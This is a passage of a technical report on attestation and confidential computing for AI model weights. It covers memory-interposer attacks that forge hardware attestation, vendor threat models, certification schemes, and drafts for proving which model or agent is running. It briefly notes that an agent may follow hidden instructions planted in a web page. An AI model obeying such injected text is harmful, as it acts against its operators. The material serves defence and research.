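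Without a common protocol, each of the three suppliers has to write an installer for each of the four kinds of monitor, 12 in all. With TEEP, each supplier packages its model once and each manufacturer builds one agent, seven in all. A fourth supplier would add one package instead of four installers. The reduction in work is smaller in practice because the code that runs a model may still have to differ between TEEs, but the hospital would have one way to see what is installed on every monitor.

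The hospital is also in a better position than a phone's owner because it buys monitors in bulk and could require, as a condition of purchase, that every device contain the key of the hospital's own TAM. It would then decide which suppliers to admit and could remove one without the manufacturer's help. The suppliers would encrypt their models so that the hospital's TAM could deliver them but not read them.

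A buyer who wants this today would have to pay for some of the development, because the agents SECOM has shown are research prototypes and the monitor makers would need to build agents for their own TEEs. A purchase contract also can't cite an RFC number for the protocol yet, but the hospital could specify draft 26 and require manufacturers to move to the RFC once it appears.

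## Physical attacks and what certificates cover

All the proofs in the earlier cases depend on a signing key that stays inside a genuine chip. The X-ray firm's key server releases the weights on the assumption that only an Intel processor in the right state could have signed the quote. In the autumn of 2025 researchers published three attacks that undermine this assumption, and a fourth followed in September 2026. Each uses an *interposer*, a small circuit board placed between a server's processor and its memory.

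WireTap and TEE.fail come from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, while KU Leuven led the work on Battering RAM and DDRop. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) write in *TEE.fail* that earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) write in *DDRop* that their board takes minutes to install and runs at the memory's normal speed, so it's harder to notice than earlier ones. The other prices below come from The Hacker News (2025) and SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, and the Intel generations come from Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025).

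| Attack | What the researchers obtained | Equipment cost | Processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Read and write access to memory protected by Intel's SGX; a way into AMD's confidential virtual machines | $50 | 3rd-generation Xeon and AMD SEV-SNP systems, with DDR4 memory |
| WireTap (2025) | Secrets from SGX, including attestation keys | No figure in Intel's notice | 3rd-generation Xeon, with DDR4 |
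| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine | Under $1,000 | 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon, Xeon 6 and AMD Zen 5, with DDR5 |
| DDRop (2026) | Control of a TDX virtual machine and forged attestation; a more limited effect on AMD | Under $200 | Intel TDX and SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 |

Of the three 2025 attacks, only TEE.fail reached GPUs. Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's evidence, which let them carry out the relay from the GPU server case and present a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. They did this without taking a key from an NVIDIA chip. Two applications, a tool for hosting Jupyter notebooks and a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no protection.

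The weakness comes from a design choice to omit some of the protections in Intel's older SGX for PCs so that server processors could protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. These processors encrypt the same data at the same address identically each time, and they cannot check whether the encrypted data they read back is the latest version. Chuang and colleagues report Intel's view that no microcode update can change the encryption engine in current processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) likewise concludes that a real fix requires new hardware.

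### Why one stolen key defeats the later checks

A verifier accepts a quote if two things are true:

Verify(PK, claims, signature) = true

PK has a certificate chain that leads back to Intel

The two conditions show that someone with the matching private key signed the claims, but neither refers to a physical machine. Everybody assumes that only a genuine processor has that key. An attacker who has extracted it can write any claims and sign them on an ordinary computer.

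Suppose the attacker sends such a quote to the X-ray firm's verifier. Each check from the key-release case now fails to help:

- The nonce is fresh, because the attacker signs the one the verifier has just sent.
- The measurements are correct, because the attacker copies the values that the firm's own program would produce.
- The debug flag is off, because the attacker writes "off".
- The security patches are up to date, because the key came from a fully patched server. Chuang and colleagues took theirs from machines with exactly this status.
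- The public key in the quote belongs to the attacker, so the broker wraps the model's key for the attacker to open.

The false machine would still pass however strict the firm made its release policy. Revoking the stolen key would stop it, but someone would first have to discover the leak, and the quote contains no evidence that the key was extracted.

The attacker also doesn't have to go near the firm's rented server. A policy that accepts any up-to-date TDX machine will accept a key from one that the attacker bought and took apart at home. Guards and cameras at the data centre help against this only if the verifier also checks which processor signed the quote.

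### What the vendors replied, and what their documents promise

Intel said that WireTap and Battering RAM are outside the protection its memory encryption offers, and that it wouldn't assign them a CVE, the standard identifier for a vulnerability. It took the same position on TEE.fail. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), which thanks the Battering RAM researchers, says the company plans no mitigations. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the same about TEE.fail. According to SC Media, both companies also put DDRop outside their threat models.

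The researchers answer that customers buy this technology so they don't have to trust the company that owns the server. KU Leuven describes it as designed to shield data "even from the cloud provider itself". Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) gives much the same account, in which the cloud company runs the chip, the chip maker secures it, and the customer controls the data.

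The vendors' documents mostly support their position. AMD (2020) presents SEV-SNP as a way for customers to protect their work from the cloud administrator, and it treats the host's firmware, hypervisor and attached devices as actively malicious. But it had already put attacks on the memory bus of a running machine out of scope, more than five years before Battering RAM. Intel points to a similar statement from 2021 that its server encryption gives limited confidentiality, and no integrity or replay protection, against physical attackers. So the promise covers an administrator's software attacks but not physical tampering by the same administrator. Chuang and colleagues accept that vendors designed server TEEs for data centres whose operators provide the physical security. They object mainly to products that use TEEs where the operator is not trusted to provide it.

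AMD's case is weaker for TEE.fail than for Battering RAM. The 2020 paper excludes "integrity" attacks on live memory, and its table of threats lists two kinds of physical attack: analysing memory chips offline and corrupting memory while the machine runs. TEE.fail does neither, because it only reads data from the memory bus. AMD cites the same table in both replies, but a customer who read it in 2020 could reasonably have thought that encryption would protect secrets from someone watching the bus. The paper also justified its exclusion by describing integrity attacks as very complex and resource-intensive, which hardly fits an attack that uses a $50 circuit board.

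A vendor may still fix a flaw that is outside its threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that requires physical access and is out of scope, but AMD released updates for it in December 2025. The flaw was in firmware, which AMD could change.

### What can be done with current processors

Intel's 5th-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors have a cryptographic integrity mode that gives additional protection against attacks that alter memory, such as Battering RAM. The mode probably does little against TEE.fail, which only reads memory, because it checks for changed data.

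The other remedies concern where the machine is. Intel advises relying parties to understand how the platforms they trust are physically protected, and says that platform owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only processors on a list of those known to be in secure places. To make this routine, *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes proving that a confidential virtual machine runs in a particular data centre, and *TEE Anchor* proposes having an organisation vouch for its machines.

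The most useful change the X-ray firm could make to its policy would be to add a list of approved processors. The data centre's operator would give the firm the identities of the processors in its rented server, and the broker would refuse all others, even if their evidence looked valid. A key extracted from an attacker's own server would then be useless. But the firm would be relying on the operator to supply the list and to keep its promise to guard those machines, so the list would give it little protection against the operator itself.

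A locked building also doesn't stop attacks that need only software. Fabricked, a software-only attack presented in a USENIX Security 2026 paper, lets a malicious cloud host read and write the memory of AMD's confidential virtual machines and forge their attestation, Tom's Hardware reports. The researchers report that it worked every time. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another software-only attack, which extracts the seed from which an older AMD server processor, EPYC Milan, derives its attestation keys. Newer firmware normally brings a new key, but an attacker with the seed can presumably derive that one too. Both attacks fall within AMD's threat model, so AMD can't call them out of scope, as it did with TEE.fail.

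New hardware may slowly improve protection against physical attacks. AMD lists "Physical & Side Channel Attack Mitigations" for its EPYC 9006 server processors but doesn't say which attacks they address, so a buyer can't yet assume they cover interposers. AMD has also announced chips with a second layer of silicon that detects tampering. But according to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, these are adaptive chips for uses such as defence and networking, and samples are due in the second half of 2027.

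Intel plans to drop SGX from its server processors after the coming Diamond Rapids generation and concentrate on TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Intel doesn't give security as the reason. TDX attestation currently depends on an SGX enclave, the one from which Chuang and colleagues took their key, so Intel will have to base it on something else. The company has promised better attestation for TDX but hasn't given dates.

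### TCG's guidance on the TPM's connection

A server's TPM is often a separate chip, so its connection to the host is exposed, as memory's is. The host sends it measurements over a simple bus. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026) deals with an attacker who can read, drop, alter or redirect those messages, send commands to the TPM, steal the chip, or start the host with firmware of their choice. The attacker might try to run a malicious kernel while the TPM reports a clean one, or to extract a secret from the TPM.

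An attacker may not need to be in the building, because some server boards already have a programmable logic chip on this bus, and someone who took it over remotely could use it as an interposer. The draft also says it is reasonable to assume that a motivated attacker will have physical access to a device at some point, because supply chains are complex.

The recommended design needs a root of trust inside the processor's own package, where an interposer can't reach. This root measures the early firmware and holds a DICE key that changes if the firmware does. The firmware uses the key to open an encrypted session with the TPM, preferably over SPDM. A second version without SPDM is meant as a stop-gap. The main threats and responses are as follows:

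| Threat | Response |
|---|---|
| The server starts with old or altered firmware | The firmware's measurement changes the processor's key and appears in its certificate |
| Somebody drops or alters a measurement on the bus | The firmware detects the interference and gives up its key until the next restart |
| Somebody diverts the measurements to a second TPM | The processor's certificate identifies the TPM it was talking to |
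| Somebody resets the TPM to erase its record | A marker that only the early firmware can create disappears with the reset |

The Trusted Computing Group advises verifiers not to rely on the ordinary PCR values in a TPM quote when judging the host's firmware. Instead, it recommends using measurements from the processor's internal root of trust, or measurements the host can prove it sent through the protected session. A data centre whose verifier only replays the event log against the PCRs, as in the GPU server case, would have to change both its software and its policy to follow this advice.

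The TPM will work with any processor, so the draft leaves the verifier to decide whether a particular pair belongs together. In practice, whoever runs the verifier has to keep a manufacturer's certificate or an inventory record for every board. The draft also leaves the operator to work out how each server keeps access to its stored secrets after a firmware update changes the DICE key.

The draft excludes bugs in legitimate firmware, theft of the TPM's or the processor's root secrets, traffic between two processors on one board, and attacks that open a chip's package. It also excludes two ways of stealing secrets from the host's memory. It doesn't mention memory interposers by name, but nothing in it would stop one, so a server could follow every recommendation and still lose its attestation key to TEE.fail.

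The guidance also helps the operator more than the tenant, because it protects a data centre from thieves, intruders and tampering during delivery, and the host TPM's quote normally goes to the operator. The guidance was a first release candidate, dated 28 May 2026, with TCG's usual notice against designing products from it.

### What a product certificate says

The X-ray firm might look to a laboratory's certificate for what the vendors don't offer. (These certificates are different from the digital ones that carry public keys.) To interpret one, the firm has to know which object the laboratory examined and how strong an attacker it assumed. Evaluators under the Common Criteria, the international scheme for judging security products, measure the attacker's strength as *attack potential*. They score an attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it takes, and a product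 passes if every attack that works scores above a set threshold.

GlobalPlatform's protection profile for TEEs sets this threshold fairly low, at a level called TEE-Low. It assumes that a skilled attacker may find a flaw in a laboratory, but that the people who then exploit it are either remote or ordinary device holders with modest means. These assumptions suit phones, where the main danger is a method that spreads to millions of devices. They don't fit an attacker who will spend weeks on a single server to get the model weights it holds.

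FIPS 140-3, the current version of NIST's standard for cryptographic modules, has four levels. Their physical requirements are roughly these:

1. Level 1 asks for production-grade components and no particular resistance to tampering.
2. Level 2 adds evidence of tampering, such as seals that break.
3. Level 3 adds stronger enclosures and erases secrets when somebody opens a cover.
4. Level 4 requires the module to detect penetration from any direction and to withstand abnormal voltage and temperature.

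StorageReview lists FIPS 140-3 Level 1 certification among the security features of Venice, AMD's EPYC 9006 generation. The certification isn't evidence that Venice can resist an interposer, because Level 1 doesn't require such resistance.

A higher level wouldn't necessarily help either, because FIPS 140 applies to a module with a defined boundary, such as the small security processor inside a larger chip. The TEE.fail attack monitors the memory modules, which are outside that boundary. Even if the AMD processor had contained a security processor validated at Level 4, the signing keys that Chuang and colleagues took from a confidential virtual machine would have been just as exposed.

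SESIP, which covers connected devices, has five levels, ranging from a manufacturer's self-assessment to the kind of evaluation that bank-card chips undergo. Resistance to physical attack is a separate, optional claim, so two products at the same level may differ in whether they claim it. PSA Certified examines a chip's root of trust. Its first level relies on a questionnaire, its second tests mainly against software attacks, and its third adds physical attacks.

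| Scheme | Object examined | Would it cover the X-ray firm's server? |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalPlatform TEE profile | A TEE in a phone or similar device | No |
| FIPS 140-3 | A cryptographic module | Individual modules in the processors, GPUs or software |
| SESIP | A connected device's platform or a part of it | Perhaps a component, such as a security chip |
| PSA Certified | A chip's root of trust | Perhaps a component, such as a controller |

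None of the four schemes was built to certify a data-centre GPU or a confidential virtual machine as a whole. That would require examining the processor, its memory encryption, the GPU, the links between them and the attestation service as one system, and each scheme covers less than that. Sales material often gives only the certification level, so a buyer should look up the certificate on the scheme's public list and read the description of what was tested.

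### Weights, insiders and states

RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, sorts attackers into five groups by their resources. The weakest are amateurs, who have up to $1,000 to spend on an operation. Criminal syndicates and insiders are in the middle, with up to $1 million. The most capable states have up to $1 billion and years to work on their highest priorities. The report recommends confidential computing to protect weights in use, along with other measures such as limiting who can access the weights.

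Amateurs can now afford the interposers if somebody else supplies the server, but they lack the access that a data-centre technician has. According to SC Media, DDRop requires both software control of the server and a few minutes with the hardware. An operator can therefore make the attack harder by never giving both to the same person, and by treating an unexplained restart or an opened chassis as a security incident. Two people could still collude, and a small data centre may not have enough staff to separate the roles.

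What the insider gains depends on how the owner has arranged the keys. If a server holds one eighth of a large model, an insider who reads its memory gets only that eighth. A forged attestation can be much worse, because the broker may release a key that decrypts the whole model. The separate shard keys from the key-release case would help if the broker tied each one to an approved processor. The broker could also require a person's approval before releasing the same key twice in a day. The X-ray firm's whole model fits on one server, so only the list of approved processors and the approval step would help it.

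The physical exclusions probably rule out relying on this hardware against a state. A state can intercept a server on its way to the data centre, recruit a technician, or legally compel the operator to give it physical access. If the operator is compelled, its promise about where the processors are offers no protection. The RAND report had already concluded that protection against the most capable states was years away and would need much more investment. The vendors' replies give no reason to expect it sooner, since both companies have said that they don't intend to stop this kind of attack on current servers.

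Confidential computing is still worth using, because it forces a thief who could otherwise have copied a file to physically open a machine. But a company whose model weights a foreign government would want should keep them on servers in buildings it controls, with its own guards and technicians, and use attestation there as a second barrier.

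## Proving which model or agent is running

In most of the earlier cases, the X-ray firm wanted proof about somebody else's machine. The hospitals that send the firm images want to know whether the model they approved produced a given answer.

Suppose a hospital has tested and approved version 5 of the firm's model. At 9:00 the hospital's software checks the server's attestation, and the firmware, the kernel and the program that runs the model all match their reference values. That program reads its weights from a file called "current". At 10:00 somebody at the firm replaces the file with a compressed model that costs half as much to run, and makes the program reload it. If the hospital requests a new quote at 10:05, the server will pass again, because the measurements cover the program but not the weights file.

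The firm could close part of this gap by having the program hash the weights whenever it loads them and extend one of the processor's runtime registers with the result. The swap at 10:00 would then change the register, and the program couldn't change it back. A hospital that knows the hash of version 5 will notice the swap the next time it asks for a quote. Several problems remain:

- Somebody has to review the program's code to confirm that it hashes every model it loads.
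- The program has to hash the copy it will actually use. If it hashes the file on disk and then reads the file again, the host can swap the file between the two reads.
- The register describes the machine, so it doesn't link a particular answer to a particular model.
- The answer also depends on the *system prompt*, the operator's standing instructions to the model, and on any tools the model can use. Either can change while the weights stay the same.

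### Proposed claims for models and agents

A verifier needs a standard way to report what it learns about a model, but the IETF's Entity Attestation Token has no claims for this. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) proposes 13 such claims. An *agent* here is a system that uses a language model to plan and act, often with tools.

| Proposed claim | Content |
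|---|---|
| ai-model-id | The model's name |
| ai-model-hash | Hash of the weights and architecture |
| model-arch-digest | Hash of the model's computational graph |
| training-data-id | Identifier of the training dataset |
| training-geo-region | Countries the training data came from |
| dp-epsilon | A privacy setting used in training, which limits what the model can reveal about any one record |
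| input-policy-digest | Hash of the rules on what the model may receive |
| data-retention-policy | How long the agent keeps data |
| owner-id | The person or organisation responsible |
| capabilities | General functions of the agent |
| allowed-apis | Addresses the agent may call |
| ai-sbom-ref | A reference to a list of the software the agent depends on |
| allowed-slice-types | Kinds of 5G network slice the agent may manage |

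An agent would present these claims when it requests access to a resource such as a protected database. The machine's hardware key signs the token's outer layer, the platform's owner signs the layer for the TEE, and the company that operates the agent signs the layer containing the model's hash. Owners of individual models can sign the claims about their own models. A lead verifier passes each layer to a specialist verifier and normally rejects the whole token if any layer fails.

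Messous and colleagues want a trusted parent, such as the TEE, to report the model's hash, so that the evidence doesn't come from the agent itself. The operator's signature may undermine this, because an operator that keeps its key outside the TEE can sign any hash, and the hospital in the example wants protection from the operator. The design also measures the agent's code and configuration into the TEE's launch digest, but the later swap wouldn't change that digest.

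None of the 13 claims covers the system prompt, though Messous and colleagues mention prompts and tools as possible additions. Many agents also call a model through another company's cloud service, so they have no weights to hash. Such an agent would report only the model's name. The verifier could match that name against a statement from the provider, but the hospital would again have to trust the provider.

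Huang (2025), in *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, had earlier proposed eight claims:

- an agent ID
- capabilities
- policy constraints
- a version for the list of capabilities
- a model fingerprint
- a "dynamic proof", such as the response to a challenge
- submodules
- endorsements from a certifying authority

The fingerprint can be a hash or just an identifier. The capabilities are less precisely defined, with entries such as "symbolic" reasoning, and a verifier has no obvious measurement to check them against. The IETF lists this draft as no longer active.

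Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, comes closest to the hospital's question, because the draft includes a signature on every answer. It names the silent replacement of a model with a cheaper one as a threat. The provider signs a chain of records, each containing a hash of the one before:

1. The first covers the training data, with one combined hash for all the documents.
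2. The second covers the weights.
3. An optional record covers *quantisation*, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory, and gives the size of the resulting errors for each layer.
4. The deployment record links a signing key to one running copy of the model and includes a hardware quote.
5. For each answer, the server signs hashes of the request, the answer and the weights, with a timestamp and a nonce.

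A hospital could keep the fifth record with the patient's file and later show which model the firm claimed to have used. But Sharif's format doesn't require the hardware quote to contain a hash of the signing key, which the quote in NIST's demonstration did contain. A dishonest provider could therefore copy the key to a server with a smaller model and keep signing the original model's weight hash. The draft also requires the customer to rebuild the signed record from the answer and its headers, but the headers lack two of the signed fields, the model's version and the deployment's ID.

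A draft published through the IETF (2026) in July proposes the narrower approach of telling a login server which instance of an agent is asking for access and which platform, model and runtime it uses, including when one agent starts another.

No IETF working group had adopted any of these four drafts in the versions described here. Huang's draft lists the RATS group in its heading, but its file name has the author's surname where an adopted draft would normally have "ietf". The draft by Messous and colleagues was due to expire on 27 August 2026, and Sharif's on 2 October, unless renewed.

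### Signing a model when it is released

A hash of the running model is useful only if the hospital knows which hash to expect. A format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) can supply it. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that lists every file in a model with its hash. The publisher signs the whole list at release. The list can include the weights, settings, datasets and *tokeniser*, which splits text into the pieces a language model reads. If the tokeniser is listed, replacing it would make the signature check fail, even if the weights were intact.

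The publisher can sign with a company certificate, a self-signed certificate, a bare key or Sigstore, an open-source service that ties a signature to a login identity so the publisher has no long-term key to guard. The person checking the model specifies whose identity to expect. A valid signature made with a self-signed certificate shows only that somebody had the matching key, so the hospital would need another way to confirm that the key belongs to the firm.

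OMS is further along than the IETF drafts because it has a working command-line tool and Python library. According to the tool's documentation, *Model Signing*, the signature file is a Sigstore bundle in JSON. Maruseac and colleagues, who work at Google, HiddenLayer and NVIDIA, plan to add details such as training sources and the hardware used, but the field for these details was not yet supported in the 2025 design.

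The signature covers only files at rest, so the firm could publish a signed version 5 and run something else. OMS therefore works better when combined with load-time measurement. The serving program could check the signed list, load the files into protected memory and put the list's hash into the runtime register. The hospital's verifier would then compare the register with a value based on the firm's published list. The firm would have to build this connection between signing and measurement itself.

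### A public record of signed statements

A dishonest firm could also sign two different models as "version 5" and show one to a regulator and the other to the hospital. Both signatures would be valid. The IETF's SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) architecture makes this easier to detect by keeping a record of what each company has signed. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The IETF published it in June as RFC 9943, on its standards track.

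It works as follows:

1. The *issuer*, here the X-ray firm, signs a statement about a product. The statement can contain just a hash, so the weights stay secret.
2. A *transparency service* checks the signature and its own published rules for accepting statements.
3. It adds the statement to a log that nobody can edit or reorder without auditors being able to tell.
4. It returns a signed *receipt*, which anyone can check without contacting the service.

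The receipt stays small because the log combines its entries in pairs. With eight statements whose hashes are h0 to h7, the log's overall hash is roughly:

root = H(h0–3 || H(h4–5 || H(h6 || h7)))

Here h0–3 is the combined hash of the first four statements, and h4–5 is the combined hash of the next two. To check the last statement, the hospital calculates h7 itself and takes h6, h4–5 and h0–3 from the receipt. If the four hashes combine to give the root the service signed, the statement is in the log. The receipt has to supply three hashes in this example, and only 20 for a log with a million statements.

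If the hospital refused any model without a receipt, the firm would have to put both versions of "version 5" in the log, where an auditor could find them. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest issuer can still sign false statements, and that the log only makes the issuer accountable afterwards. The firm can also run a model it never registered, unless attestation rules that out. A companion document, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), specifies how software communicates with a transparency service and was still a draft in May.

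Several people have proposed using SCITT for what an agent does, as well as for what it is made of:

- Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, has the agent's operator sign a record of each important action, while an independent custodian keeps the log.
- Munoz (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records*, records the decision to allow, deny or challenge an action before the agent carries it out.
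- Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT Transparency Logs*, records the requests that a system refused.

These three are also individual drafts. *Verifiable Agent Conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026) proposes a related format that would record whole conversations, though its February working copy still allowed unsigned records for use in development.

Kamimura points out a limit that probably applies to all of them: a log can prove what an operator recorded but not that the record is complete. An operator could hide a harmful action by leaving it out. To prevent this, the agent would have to be able to act only through the software that writes the log, and attestation would have to show that this software is running.

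### Proving how a company trained or tested a model

Laminator, a research system from 2025, uses a TEE to prove facts about a model without revealing the model or its data. AI companies publish "model cards" that describe a model's training and accuracy, but readers usually have to take them on trust. Laminator replaces some of the entries with signed evidence. Asokan, who worked on Laminator and a 2026 successor, PAL\*M, describes both in *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*.

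A small program called a *measurer* runs inside the TEE. It carries out an operation, such as testing the model, and hashes everything that went in and came out. The TEE then signs the hashes. The four kinds of proof are:

| Proof | What it links together |
|---|---|
| Attribute distribution | A dataset and its make-up, such as the share of women in it |
| Training | A model, its training data, its architecture and its training settings |
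| Evaluation | A model, a test dataset and a score |
| Inference | A model, a question and an answer |

Laminator runs in Intel's SGX and handles only small classifiers. The training and evaluation proofs added at most 0.35% to the running time, and the dataset proof at most 2.05%. Proving a single answer added between 39% and 3,955%, because a small classifier answers almost instantly and each attestation takes a fixed time. Laminator reduced this to between 0.17% and 1.17% by having the enclave create a signing key, attest to the key once, and then sign each answer with it.

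PAL\*M extends the idea to language models. It runs in an Intel TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU, and each proof includes the GPU's own attestation. PAL\*M was tested with three models, the largest being Llama-3.1-8B.

Large training datasets usually stay on disk, outside the protected memory, and the training program reads records from them in random order. If PAL\*M hashed the dataset first and read it later, the host could change the records in between. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as the program reads it, using a *multiset hash*, which gives the same result whatever order the records come in. A toy version would add up the records' hashes, since order doesn't affect the sum.

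This protection is expensive for proofs about the dataset itself:

| Operation in PAL\*M | Extra time, data on disk | Extra time, data in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a dataset's make-up | 67.95% | 0.015% |
| Training | 5.66% | 0.01% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.72% to 1.35% | 0.09% to 0.18% |
| Evaluation | 0.17% to 10.11% | 0.12% to 2.60% |

A company incurs the first overhead only once for each dataset. Single answers took 43% to 64% longer, and answers within a longer session took 4% to 11% longer. The delay may be acceptable for an X-ray report but probably not for a busy chatbot. The main alternative, a mathematical proof that needs no trusted hardware, is much slower. Asokan cites about 13 minutes to prove one answer from a language model.

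PAL\*M works with one processor and one GPU, so it can't yet cover a model spread over the X-ray firm's eight GPUs, or the training of a large model on thousands. Asokan also lists side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing, and attacks on the program while it runs. The interposer attacks are an even greater concern here than in the key-release case, because the company making the claim has a reason to forge the proof and, if it owns the server, all the time it needs with the hardware.

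### Plans from TCG and GlobalPlatform

TCG and GlobalPlatform have both said that their technology should help secure AI, but the documents that say so don't specify how to identify a model. TCG's short article *Securing Edge AI through trusted computing* (2025) credits TPMs with protecting models and ensuring that they "perform as intended". The latter claim is too strong, since a TPM can help show that a model is unaltered but can't show that it works well. The article also describes a demonstration with a firmware TPM from SecEdge, a member company, in which a trusted application checks and decrypts an AI application before loading it. This protects the model on the device but doesn't give a remote user a standard claim about which model answered.

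GlobalPlatform has joined a UN group, the International Telecommunication Union's Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI (TIDA). GlobalPlatform expects agents to log in and make payments on people's behalf, and it is working on this through the group and its own task force on digital wallets. ITU focus groups do preparatory work, and their reports aren't standards. GlobalPlatform's TEE committee published two documents in 2026, the updated TEE interface and a paper on software countermeasures. A buyer couldn't cite either one in a contract as a way to identify an agent.

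### What a matching hash is worth

Even a perfect proof of a model's identity, like the signature on the camera's updates, gives no direct information about behaviour. A tiny change to one weight produces a completely different hash, even though the model's answers may stay the same. A new system prompt can also change the answers a great deal without affecting the hash of the weights.

This objection is correct, but proof of identity can still connect a test of a model to the model a company deploys. Suppose an independent laboratory tests version 5 on 10,000 X-rays and reports that the model finds 94% of fractures. Without proof of identity, the hospital has to trust that the firm deployed the model it sent to the laboratory. Laminator's evaluation proof contains the model's hash, and so does its proof for each answer. If the hashes match, the hospital knows that the 94% applies to the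 model it is using. The firm could still have trained the model on the test images, so the laboratory has to choose images the firm has never seen.

The laboratory's result is tied to the exact hash of version 5, so it no longer applies if the firm compresses the model, which changes the hash. PAL\*M can prove that the compressed model came from version 5, but not that it still finds 94% of fractures, so the laboratory would have to test it again. Retesting is reasonable for a firm that releases a few models a year, but a company that adjusts its model every week would need a quick, automatic test, or a rule agreed in advance about which changes don't require retesting.

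The argument is weaker for agents than for the X-ray model. The X-ray model takes one image and returns one answer, so a test on similar images is a fair guide to how it will perform. An agent may read a web page with hidden instructions and follow them, without any change to its weights, prompt or tools. Asokan lists proving where an agent's outside data came from as future work. Until such proof is possible, a company that lets an agent spend money or change records should limit what the agent is allowed to do, even if it can prove which agent it is running.

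## ETSI's requirements for AI computing platforms and NIST's AI security controls

ETSI and NIST have begun to write documents that start from the AI system and work down to the hardware, whereas most of the specifications in the earlier cases start from a chip, a TEE or an update file. The X-ray firm would like to cite one of the ETSI or NIST documents in its contract with the data centre, instead of a dozen separate specifications.

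The closest candidate is ETSI's *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), published in May as TS 104 033. It is for designers of AI computing platforms, the machines and basic software that train or run models. It covers platforms in data centres and at the *edge*, or smaller machines close to where the data comes from. Makers of phones and embedded devices may adapt it. SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases standard on Securing AI computing platforms* (2026) quotes Scott Cadzow, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible, as calling it a step towards "concrete and actionable" requirements. Some of the requirements are concrete, but several that matter most to the X-ray firm are only recommendations.

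### A root of trust for the host and another for the accelerator

ETSI divides a platform into three layers:

- The *hardware layer* has the processors, AI accelerators, network cards and secure storage.
- The *basic software layer* has the operating system, the chip makers' development kits, and the software that divides a machine into virtual machines or containers.
- The *application enabling layer* has the deep-learning frameworks and the management tools.

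ETSI describes 22 security components across these layers, 13 of them in the hardware. Many come in pairs because the host and each accelerator have their own. Each has start-up code that nobody should be able to alter, a root of trust that stores and reports measurements, a unique key set at the factory, and a TEE. The host's root of trust usually sits on the motherboard, and the accelerator's is on its own chip or board. A module in the basic software layer collects measurements from both and handles remote attestation.

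This is close to how the X-ray firm's rented server already works, with a TPM for the host and a signing key fused into each GPU. The separation is useful because if a single root on the motherboard also reported on the GPU, an attacker who took over the host's firmware could forge a clean report for the GPU. ETSI doesn't specify separate roots of trust for network cards, the switches between GPUs or the BMC.

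### Nine steps to one confidential environment

An annex explains how to join a TEE on the host and a TEE on an accelerator into a single confidential environment:

1. An administrator asks for a new environment.
2. The platform's security management software checks that the administrator has permission and that enough capacity is free, then starts the set-up.
3. A security program in the host's TEE measures the host side and creates that half of the environment.
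4. The program asks its counterpart on the accelerator to create the other half.
5. The accelerator measures its own side and creates its half.
6. The accelerator sends its measurement to the host.
7. The host verifies the measurement, using local or remote attestation.
8. If the administrator's security policy calls for encryption, the two sides agree on a key, for example through a Diffie-Hellman exchange.
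9. The host tells the management software that the environment is ready.

According to ETSI, only the environment's owner can then use it, and even the administrators of the operating system and the hypervisor cannot.

Step 8 is optional because ETSI lets a designer protect the link by isolation instead of encryption, for instance by marking data so the hardware keeps it separate. Isolation can stop another tenant's software from reaching the data, but it wouldn't stop a technician from reading it with a probe attached to the link.

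The X-ray firm's key server is not involved in these steps. The host checks the accelerator, but nobody outside the data centre checks the host before the environment is ready. The firm could add its own check after step 9, since the platform ETSI describes can perform remote attestation, but it would have to find the formats and the protocol elsewhere.

ETSI also doesn't require the accelerator that agrees on the key in step 8 to prove that it sent the measurement in step 6. An operator could therefore try the relay from the GPU server case, with a genuine accelerator supplying the measurement and a tampered one receiving the data. A designer can prevent this by having the accelerator sign its part of the key exchange with the key that signed its measurement.

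The annexes define 15 internal connections between components, but none between accelerators. When a model is spread over the firm's eight GPUs, much of its traffic travels over links between them.

One of the 15 entries appears to contain a mistake. Its heading describes a connection between the accelerator's unique key and the accelerator's own TEE, but the text describes sending the key to the host's TEE. A designer who followed the text would move the accelerator's most sensitive secret onto a different chip.

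### What a designer has to do

In ETSI documents "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so the verb decides what a buyer can insist on.

| Force | Examples from TS 104 033 |
|---|---|
| "Shall" | Secure boot; disabling debugging ports after manufacture; no remote log-in with full administrator rights; keeping tenants out of each other's share of an accelerator |
| "Should" | Checking a model's integrity before it runs; protecting the link between processor and accelerator; isolating tenants in hardware instead of software; decryption that works only on a chosen accelerator |
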